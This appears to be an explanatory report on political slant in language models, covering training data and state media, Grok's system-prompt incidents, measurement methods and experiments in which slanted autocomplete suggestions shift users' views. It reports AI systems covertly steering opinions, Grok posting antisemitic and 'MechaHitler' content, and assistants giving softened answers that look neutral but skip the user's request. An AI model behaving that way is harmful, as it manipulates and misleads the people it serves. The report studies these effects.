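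The results are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. A log-odds of x corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so 0 means 50%. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the log-odds of siding with China rose from −0.15 before post-training to +2.91 after it, which is a rise in probability from about 46% to about 95%.

All three Western models moved against China. The Chinese models varied more, as this table of probabilities converted from the average log-odds shows:

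| Model | Base version sides with China | Chat version | Chat version after brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 46% | 95% | 70% |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | 44% | 54% | 41% |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | 19% | 48% | 8% |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | 38% | 33% | 41% |

Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and even that result depends on the method. When Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasoning first, its log-odds fell to +0.84 and its answers split almost evenly between China and the other country.

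Qwen's preference was hard to remove with an instruction. When Bladon and Bent told it to answer as neutrally as possible, its probability of calling China's side more justified fell from about 96% to 80%. Qwen showed a similar preference among invented countries, favouring "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least, while the French model Mistral put Bretherland first. The models' training data contained nothing about either country, so they must have been responding to the sound of the names.

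In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect from its maker's country. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight. One of the six, GLM, had an unusual base version that leaned strongly against China even before post-training. That version may already have been trained on instruction data, in which case it isn't a true base model. Without GLM, five of six families fit the pattern.

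The multiple-choice format may also hide preferences that a base model would show in ordinary text. The base version of Mistral gave almost no probability to either answer letter. All seven models have 7 to 9 billion weights, so much larger commercial models may behave differently.

### How both findings can hold

Ceron and colleagues found political positions already in base models, while Bladon and Bent found base models close to neutral. Both can be right, partly because they asked about different things. Training text leans consistently to one side on welfare and the environment. But in disputes between countries, writers from many countries defend their own side, so their views may partly cancel out.

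The comparisons also differ. A correlation measures whether a model ranks policies in the same order as its training text does, from most to least favoured. Post-training could make all of the model's positions much stronger without changing that order, and the correlation would hardly change. Bladon and Bent compared each chat model with its own base version, which is a better way to detect a change in strength.

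Pretraining text may also determine which views are available and how common they are, while post-training determines which ones the assistant gives by default. That would fit both results, though neither study tested it.

However, text alone can change how favourably a model describes a country, so the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* goes too far. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 2 on Chinese newspaper articles that the government had scripted, then gave it ordinary English-language post-training. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Random Chinese web pages had a weaker effect, as did other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates.

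When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on scripted articles denied it and cited the "people's democracy". This experiment is better evidence of cause than Ceron and colleagues' correlation, because the researchers changed the training text themselves. But Llama 2 had little earlier training on Chinese text, and the articles were concentrated near the end of training, so the same 6,400 articles scattered through a normal pretraining set would probably have much less effect.

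Bladon and Bent couldn't tell which part of post-training shifted the preferences of the models they studied, or whether anyone intended the shift. Alibaba may have wanted a chatbot that favours China, or the preference may be a side effect of training it to be polite and avoid trouble.

### Makers' countries and their models

If makers shape their models' politics, the effect should also appear in answers to ordinary questions. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model then read the description and rated the writer's opinion of the person from "very negative" to "very positive". Each figure was tagged with the causes they supported or opposed, so the team could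 average the ratings by cause.

Western models were relatively favourable to supporters of human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arabic-speaking countries were relatively unfavourable to them. Russian models were more favourable to figures associated with Russia and the Soviet Union, and Chinese models were especially negative about China's critics. The gap was even wider between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models gave much better ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The figures the Chinese models rated much higher were mostly Chinese, Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders.

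Models from the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to figures who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini, so Grok was not yet an outlier in late 2024. In China, answers from Alibaba's Qwen reflected a more international outlook than those from the model made by Baidu, which sells mainly to the domestic market.

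The title of the study by Buyl and colleagues goes beyond its evidence, because they did not try to identify causes. A Chinese model could favour Chinese leaders because of its makers' views, the law, or the Chinese text it was trained on. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use chatbots (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026).

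A model doesn't always favour its maker's country. In *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), four models rated identical policies, such as a shared customs platform, presented as backed by the US, the EU, China or Russia. GPT-5 gave them an average of 80.5 out of 100 with American backing and 66.6 with Chinese backing. Gemini gave 85.0 and 49.9. China's DeepSeek made almost no distinction when it gave only a number, but when it also had to justify its rating, it gave 74.8 with American backing and 61.5 with Chinese. Each pairing of policy and backer had only ten runs. Some caution about a backer may also be reasonable, since distrust between countries can affect whether a shared platform works.

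### Positions that a state requires

Chinese law limits the politics a maker can give its model. Rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A company can comply by filtering its training text, post-training the model, or checking answers before users see them.

Users can tell when a model refuses to discuss a subject, but it is harder to spot when an answer reframes it. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift towards such answers in models that interpret images. Its tests included pictures that censors had removed from the Chinese internet. Bladon and Bent's scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, so their near-neutral results for three Chinese models don't show how those models handle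 the most sensitive subjects.

States can also influence models made abroad through their training data. In a large open training set, Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents to text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is 1.64% of the Chinese documents, or 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. A foreign company couldn't remove most of this text by blocking official websites, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site and the rest had spread to other pages.

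The effect seems to reach commercial models. Waight and colleagues report that nine annotators compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, without knowing which language each answer came from. The annotators judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Chinese text could be more favourable to China for reasons other than propaganda, so the language gap alone doesn't prove state influence, but the training experiment makes state influence a more plausible explanation.

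Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media because they have less other text to dilute it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media's share of all Uyghur web data as high as 17.8%. A Uyghur speaker could therefore get Beijing's account from an American chatbot whose makers have never considered the matter.

### Models built for one side

Making a model partisan on purpose is cheap. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an OpenAI model on a few thousand conservative answers, and called the result RightWingGPT. He later made a left-leaning counterpart. These early experiments showed that a small set of examples could move an existing model's politics in either direction.

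The social network Gab has since built a public conservative chatbot, Arya. In Brookings' tests, it gave conservative answers to almost every question and scored at the far right of a Pew political quiz. When asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20, whereas nearly every other chatbot refused or gave both 50. But the training seems to have made it less reliable. Arya's answers to 42.5% of questions varied over three attempts, and it sometimes scrambled words, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree".

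An openly partisan model has one advantage over a covertly slanted one because its users know it is slanted. If our tenant asked Arya about rent control, she would expect a conservative answer and could discount it.

### Grok and its system prompt

Grok is the main example of an owner's views appearing in a chatbot presented as neutral. Musk's company, xAI, runs it on his social network X and has repeatedly edited its system prompt.

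In February 2025, users found that Grok was ignoring sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The Verge's *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’* reports that xAI blamed an employee for changing the prompt. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review of every change and set up a team to monitor for incidents around the clock.

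In new official instructions in early July, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). xAI also told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

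xAI apologised and gave a technical explanation, which Radio Big Boy (2025) reproduces. For 16 hours, outdated code outside the language model had made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. That may explain why Grok repeated extremist material, but Czopek concludes that its instructions probably contributed as well.

Musk also intervened personally. That July, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. Brookings notes that by the next day a new version gave low birth rates as the answer.

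The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. Between May and July, more than half of the answers moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. But answers on social issues moved left, according to Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. An owner can evidently change a chatbot's politics in a day, but may not get exactly the result he wants.

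Brookings attributes Grok's rightward shift to fine-tuning, but the system prompt seems a likelier cause. xAI sold businesses a version without the editorial instructions in the public version's system prompt, and The Decoder reports that the business version gave more neutral answers to the same questions. If fine-tuning had caused most of the shift, both versions should have moved right.

xAI's explanations for February and May, even if completely true, are not very reassuring. They mean that one employee could change the political answers of a widely used chatbot, and that the company's review process failed to stop it twice in four months. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice such changes, but it doesn't reveal the training data, the raters' guidance or any code that adds further instructions.

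### The sources a chatbot searches

Many chatbots search the web before answering, so their choice of sources can add a slant even if the weights and the system prompt have none. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions on controversial questions. According to Techyes' *Grok ai uses elon musks opinions for controversial questions*, the programmer Simon Willison thought xAI might not have intended this, because the system prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. Field's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* reports that xAI then changed Grok's instructions to require "independent analysis".

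Before the 2026 midterms, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and told them not to hedge. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok often used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, but its search results also included X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%.

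Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). This suggests that its recommendations depended heavily on what it found online. But the model also generates its own search queries, so a slant in its training can affect which sources it finds. Convovo noticed extra hidden instructions in some of the Grok requests, which makes it harder to separate the model's own tendencies from its maker's later changes.

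OpenAI objected that the study used its developer interface and required a choice, whereas ChatGPT refuses to tell people how to vote. That objection is fair for everyday use, but Parikh reportedly later used simple prompts to get recommendations from the consumer apps, and these largely matched the earlier ones (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). Parikh expects the same leanings to affect milder questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

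Partisan sources don't guarantee partisan answers. Truth Social, Trump's social network, has a chatbot called Truth Search that runs on the search engine Perplexity. In Brookings' tests, it cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet its quiz answers were left of centre. Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited one article on public broadcasting, along with others on the Chinese Communist Party and Trump at the United Nations.

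## How a chatbot's political slant is measured

Gab's chatbot Arya scored at the far right on Brookings' multiple-choice quiz. But when Schaul (2026) had it write short answers to open questions for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed Arya between the two tests. A model might also pick the conservative option in a quiz but use the arguments most common in its training text when it writes its own answers.

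### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to give the model a quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. The answers place the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. According to Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political tests in 2023, and 14 of them put it on the left. A year later he tested 24 models and found 23 left of centre. Another team used statements from voting-advice websites and found that ChatGPT supported rent controls, flight taxes and abortion rights.

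Quizzes are easy to run, repeat and compare with people's results. However, they record only the chosen option, not any reasons the model gives for it, and small changes in wording or format can change the choice. They are also unlike most real conversations. If our tenant asks about rent caps, she probably wants an explanation or a letter, not a multiple-choice answer.

A Danish study combined a quiz with a more realistic task. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on statements from the "candidate tests" that match Danish voters with politicians. All the models came out in the centre or left of it, close to the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative, according to *Researchers*, the University of Copenhagen's press release on the study.

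The team then created fictional voters, gave them real candidates' answers as their opinions, and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the centrist Moderates, and Liberal Alliance on the free-market right. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The extra recommendations for Liberal Alliance could not have been predicted from the quiz results, so a model's own position is a poor predictor of the advice it gives.

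### Matching answers to opinion polls

A different approach is to ask which people a model's answers resemble. OpinionQA, a 2023 dataset, compares models' answers to poll questions with those of 60 US demographic groups.

The comparison covers the whole spread of opinion in a group. Suppose 70% of retired tenants support a rent cap and 30% oppose it. A model that answers "support" with 70% probability matches them perfectly, while one that always answers "support" matches them less well, even though it agrees with the majority.

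Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) found that the models of the time poorly reflected the views of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and people who regularly attended religious services. Models further trained with human feedback were less representative of the general public than models without that training. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still useful for finding groups whose views a model reflects poorly.

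Comparing a chatbot's answers with national opinion can't show whether it treats its users fairly. If 70% of the public supported a rent cap, a chatbot could match national opinion exactly by telling seven users in ten to support the cap and the other three to oppose it, but that wouldn't help any of them.

### Scoring what a model writes

Many researchers now score text that models have written freely. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi had 27 models write a short essay on each Political Compass statement, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with the statement. On a sample of 248 essays, its ratings matched the researchers' own about 90% of the time.

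They also told each model to write from eight extreme political positions, such as right-wing authoritarian, to find the range of views it would express. Depending on the model, this range covered between 0.3% and 67.5% of the possible space. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the widest range, although its default position was clearly left-wing and libertarian. DeepSeek-R1's default was near the centre, but it covered only 1.3% of the space. A landlord who wanted a strong letter against the cap might therefore get more help from Gemini than from DeepSeek, despite Gemini's more left-wing score.

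Some of the default positions are doubtful. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got identical scores, close to the economic centre and moderately authoritarian. The most likely explanation is that both wrote neutral essays and the test's scoring puts every neutral respondent at that point.

Schaul used questions that political scientists had designed to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder gives the share of answers that presented only left-leaning arguments:

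| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on trans rights that matched Elon Musk's public position. The small differences in the table mean little, because there were only about 30 questions, and the gap between Claude and Grok is a single answer.

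Human marking is slow, so most large tests use a language model as the grader, and the grader may have its own slant. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Such a grader could mark a neutral answer as left-leaning and miss a far-right one. Schaul checked the reporter's marks against an OpenAI model's, and the two matched in 98% of cases, though sorting a 30-word answer is much easier than placing a news article on a scale.

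### Ratings by people from both parties

Researchers can measure slant as users perceive it by asking them directly. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The participants saw the answers head to head, without the models' names, and made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

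Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies tested, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. xAI's models had the second largest, although Musk has complained about left-wing AI.

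One question was whether the US should keep or abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model's answer supported abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and added that the states remain divided.

That short instruction made answers seem noticeably less left-leaning, especially to Republicans. People also rated the neutral answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use a model that gave them. Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position. This fills a gap in the experiment by Eder and colleagues, which had no neutral assistant. A company may therefore be able to please its users without flattering their politics, at least in a single answer.

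DeepSeek's models were, on average, indistinguishable from neutral in these ratings, but a newer DeepSeek model came second in the Post's ranking. The two results can't show whether DeepSeek moved left, because the model, the answer length and the scoring all changed.

### How opposite tilts cancel out

These methods usually produce an average, which can hide a lot. Suppose researchers ask a model to write a left-leaning letter and a right-leaning letter on each of two subjects. Raters from both parties score how persuasive each letter is, from 0 to 10. The slant on a subject is the right-leaning letter's score minus the left-leaning letter's, so a negative number means the model helped the left more.

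| Subject | Left-leaning letter | Right-leaning letter | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent cap | 9 | 5 | −4 |
| Gun control | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

A model that scored 6.5 on all four letters would also have an average slant of 0. Researchers can tell the two models apart by ignoring the minus signs and averaging the sizes of the tilts, which gives 4 for the first model and 0 for the second. The first model's good letter against gun control does not help the landlord who got the weaker letter about rent.

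Even a perfectly balanced model would have an average size a little above 0, because chance differences between raters don't cancel out when the plus and minus signs are dropped. Researchers need several letters and several raters for each subject to tell a real tilt from this noise.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, argue that so many studies find chatbots moderate or only slightly left-leaning because the chatbots' left and right tilts offset each other. They compared 31 models with American politicians, judges and voters, using a method that political scientists developed for legislatures. The method maps legislators so that those who often vote the same way are close together, and a model that "votes" on the same bills can be added to the map.

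To compare the models with Congress, the researchers told each one to pretend to be a member of the House and vote on 495 bills from 2023 and 2024. On the dimension that separates the parties, the models fell between Democrats and Republicans. On a second dimension, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress.

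The models also ruled on 59 Supreme Court cases. Most models fell between the court's liberals and conservatives, with a large cluster just to the left of Neil Gorsuch, the most moderate of the conservative justices.

The models looked much less moderate when compared with ordinary voters. Aldahoul and colleagues took 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans and placed both voters and models on a scale from −5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican). Strong Democrats averaged −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat, while GPT-4o was well to the left of strong Democrats. The same models can therefore look centrist or left-wing depending on the questions and the people they are compared with.

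A single scale also leaves out most of what people disagree about. This one accounted for only 32% of the variation in voters' answers. Aldahoul and colleagues separated the survey by topic and found that a single model could be to the left of strong Democrats on some subjects and to the right of strong Republicans on others. Most American voters also have mixed views, and fewer than 20% are consistently liberal or conservative. Political scientists call many voters moderates, but many hold strong opinions, some on the left and some on the right.

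Some of the models' inconsistency may be confusion. The most conservative model in all three comparisons was the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, which may not have understood a bill well enough to take a position on it. Asking a model to play a congressman or a voter could also change its answers. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, avoid such roles for this reason and test models topic by topic. But the warning about averages doesn't depend on the role-play, and it also applies to the makers' scores.

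### The makers' own tests

Anthropic tests whether its models give both sides the same quality of help. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. A Claude model acts as the grader and compares the depth, engagement and evidence in the two answers. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. The grader separately records refusals and whether an answer acknowledges opposing views.

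In Anthropic's November 2025 test, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic considers the top four roughly equal. It had graded its rivals with its own model, which could raise suspicions of bias, so it repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of individual pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%.

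The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The softened letter from the tenant's assistant is such an answer, and whether it counts as slant would depend on the grader.

Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The score rose because the newer model was fairer in handling requests for funny political stories and for attempts to convince the user. Refusals of political requests fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

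In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, found no published details of the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that result. The site ran its own 36 pairs through Haiku and Sonnet, and a grader from another company passed between 34 and 36 of them. That is consistent with 99%, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm it, because a model that treated one pair in thirteen unfairly would still pass all 36 about 6% of the time.

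OpenAI measures something different, which is how far an answer departs from objectivity when the user's question has a slant. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". One charged question about the US border describes "racist border militarization", and its conservative counterpart describes an invasion. A GPT-5 model scores each answer from 0 to 1, looking for five faults:

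- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing a political question without good reason

The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst results were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little or no bias. Charged questions produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal ones produced the most. These figures, from October 2025, are the latest OpenAI has published using this method, and they predate GPT-5.5, the model the Post tested.

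OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, so the share of political answers that show bias would be a more useful figure. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts politics, policy and social issues at about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude. If these topics were equally common in ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than about 1 in 600 political answers show signs of bias.

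That is still very far from the Post's 80%. Many political requests are for facts or summaries, which leave less room for a one-sided argument, while the Post asked only about contested policies. The makers also use a different standard. Anthropic's test mostly checks whether a model will help both sides when asked. A model can do that perfectly and still argue for abolition when someone asks a plain question about the death penalty.

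### Sensitivity to wording

The usual criticism of these tests is that a model's answer changes with the wording of the question, so a score may reflect the researcher's phrasing. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed only the political slant of the wording and found that the effect can be large.

Repeating the same question doesn't show how much the answer depends on the wording. Schaul asked every question five times, and Aldahoul and colleagues found that their models answered identical prompts very consistently, but a model can answer one wording consistently and still answer another differently. It is better to use many versions, as Ceron and colleagues did, and to report how much the answers vary. OpenAI, which used five versions, went further by treating the effect of wording as a result in itself. Users also phrase questions in slanted ways, so a model that changes sides with the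 wording has a real fault, which an average over many versions would hide.

### Programming interfaces and real products

Most researchers test models through a programming interface, which sends requests straight to the model. The chatbot's own app adds the maker's system prompt and often web search and memory. Google and OpenAI told Schaul they couldn't reproduce the Post's results. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more room for context.

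The complaint about length is only partly convincing. A 30-word limit makes it harder to present two sides, but Gemini still did so in 93% of its answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used almost the same instructions with longer answers, and people still saw a left-wing slant in most models.

The objection about system prompts is stronger. Anthropic found that the public version of Mythos 5.1 showed a clear improvement without a system prompt, but performed about as well as other recent Claude models on Claude.ai, where a system prompt tells the model to be even-handed. A test through the programming interface could therefore show a difference that Claude.ai users never see. But many people use these models inside other companies' products. If the landlord's app uses a model without Anthropic's system prompt, the result without the prompt is closer to what the tenant gets.

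The makers' tests also leave out parts of the product. OpenAI excluded web search, though search results seem to have influenced Grok's candidate recommendations. Anthropic's test covers one answer to one short request, so it can't detect a slant that builds up over a long conversation. Researchers can get closer to real use by testing chatbots through people's own accounts, as the Princeton audit did, but this is slower and covers fewer questions.

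Real users' requests also differ from those in most tests. In a week's sample of 250,000 conversations in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic found that about 0.01% of US conversations asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, mostly to get information. But people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, where voters know less. Tests that force a choice are therefore unrepresentative of political conversations in general, but they are quite relevant to ballot measures such as a local rent cap.

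### Perceived slant and accuracy

An answer can seem slanted and still be correct. The Decoder objects that on some of the Post's topics, right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model that gave both sides equal weight would mislead its users. A correct answer can also seem right-leaning. If the tenant asks whether rent caps reduce new building, an accurate account of the evidence may seem to her to be biased in favour of landlords.

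Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that their study measures how users see a model's default answers, whatever the company intended. Most of their questions also depended on values. People can agree on every fact about the death penalty and still disagree about whether to keep it, so an answer that argues only for abolition has left something out. Democrats saw the slant too, which helps the study's case because Democrats have little reason to mistake a fact that favours the left for bias.

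That reply doesn't cover questions with a correct answer, which are also a problem for paired tests. If one request in a pair rests on a false claim, an honest model can't offer equally strong evidence for both, and the grader may mark it down for the difference. A company that trained its model to raise the score could end up with one that politely defends falsehoods, so it needs a separate check for accuracy. Hall and his colleagues plan to test how people perceive answers to questions where the facts are clear. Hall told Harrison that people may see bias in an assistant's tone even when it offers only facts.

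## How a slanted assistant changes its user's views

A political slant in an assistant's answers matters mostly because it could change what people think. In short experiments it does change their views, even when the assistant only suggests the next few words and most users don't notice. But people in those experiments spend several minutes on a subject the researchers chose. In an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot that slipped arguments about one policy into everyday conversations hardly changed opinions of that policy.

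### Suggestions in the user's own writing

Suppose the tenant types "A rent cap would" and the assistant suggests "discourage owners from building" in grey text. She hasn't asked for an opinion. She can accept the words by pressing one key or keep typing.

Research on whether such suggestions change opinions on public issues goes back to Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society, as part of a mock online discussion. One group wrote unaided. The others got suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and a hidden prompt made the model argue that social media is either good or bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant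 had a similar effect in the other direction.

Some participants were probably just saving time, since those who finished fastest wrote the most slanted posts. But their opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. People using an assistant still wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. But 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested took the intended side, a much stronger slant than in most commercial products.

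Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the model's suggestions favoured than those of people who wrote without help. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less.

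In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with slanted suggestions from GPT-4. Their views shifted from their earlier positions in the direction of the suggestions, while the control group's views did not change.

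Most users in these experiments thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Jakesch and colleagues found that only 30% of users called the suggestions unbalanced when the slant went against their own view, compared with 10% when it matched. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

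### Why people might come to believe what they write

The researchers' main explanation is that people adjust their opinions to fit what they have written. This could happen in several ways. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm view work out what they think partly from what they have said or done, so a tenant who has just written three sentences against rent caps may conclude that she has doubts about them. She might also feel uncomfortable that what she wrote doesn't match her opinion, and change the opinion. Or the arguments she has just used may come to mind first when someone asks what she thinks.

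Some evidence supports these explanations. Jakesch and colleagues found that the posts were slanted from the first sentence. If the suggestions had worked by convincing people, the slant should have grown as the writers read more arguments. The weaker effect of the static list also suggests that writing matters.

About 30% of the people using the assistant in the first of the 2026 experiments accepted none of its suggestions, but according to Dolan, their opinions shifted as well. They may have put the suggested ideas into their own words, or reading the suggestions while writing may have been enough to change their views. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. The experiments also measured only short-term effects.

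### Slant in the answers people ask for

When a user asks an assistant for information, what it emphasises can influence her views. Matthew Shu and colleagues tested this with accounts of historical events. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports that 1,912 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests for more representation of ethnic minorities in universities. Some read GPT-4o's default summaries and others read Wikipedia's entries. Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) reports that the AI summaries changed readers' social and political opinions, even though the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions.

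The researchers call the effects modest but suggest that they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. AI summaries in search results could have a similar influence on people who never use a chatbot. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results pages and found that the AI summaries affected their views on publicly debated issues (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*).

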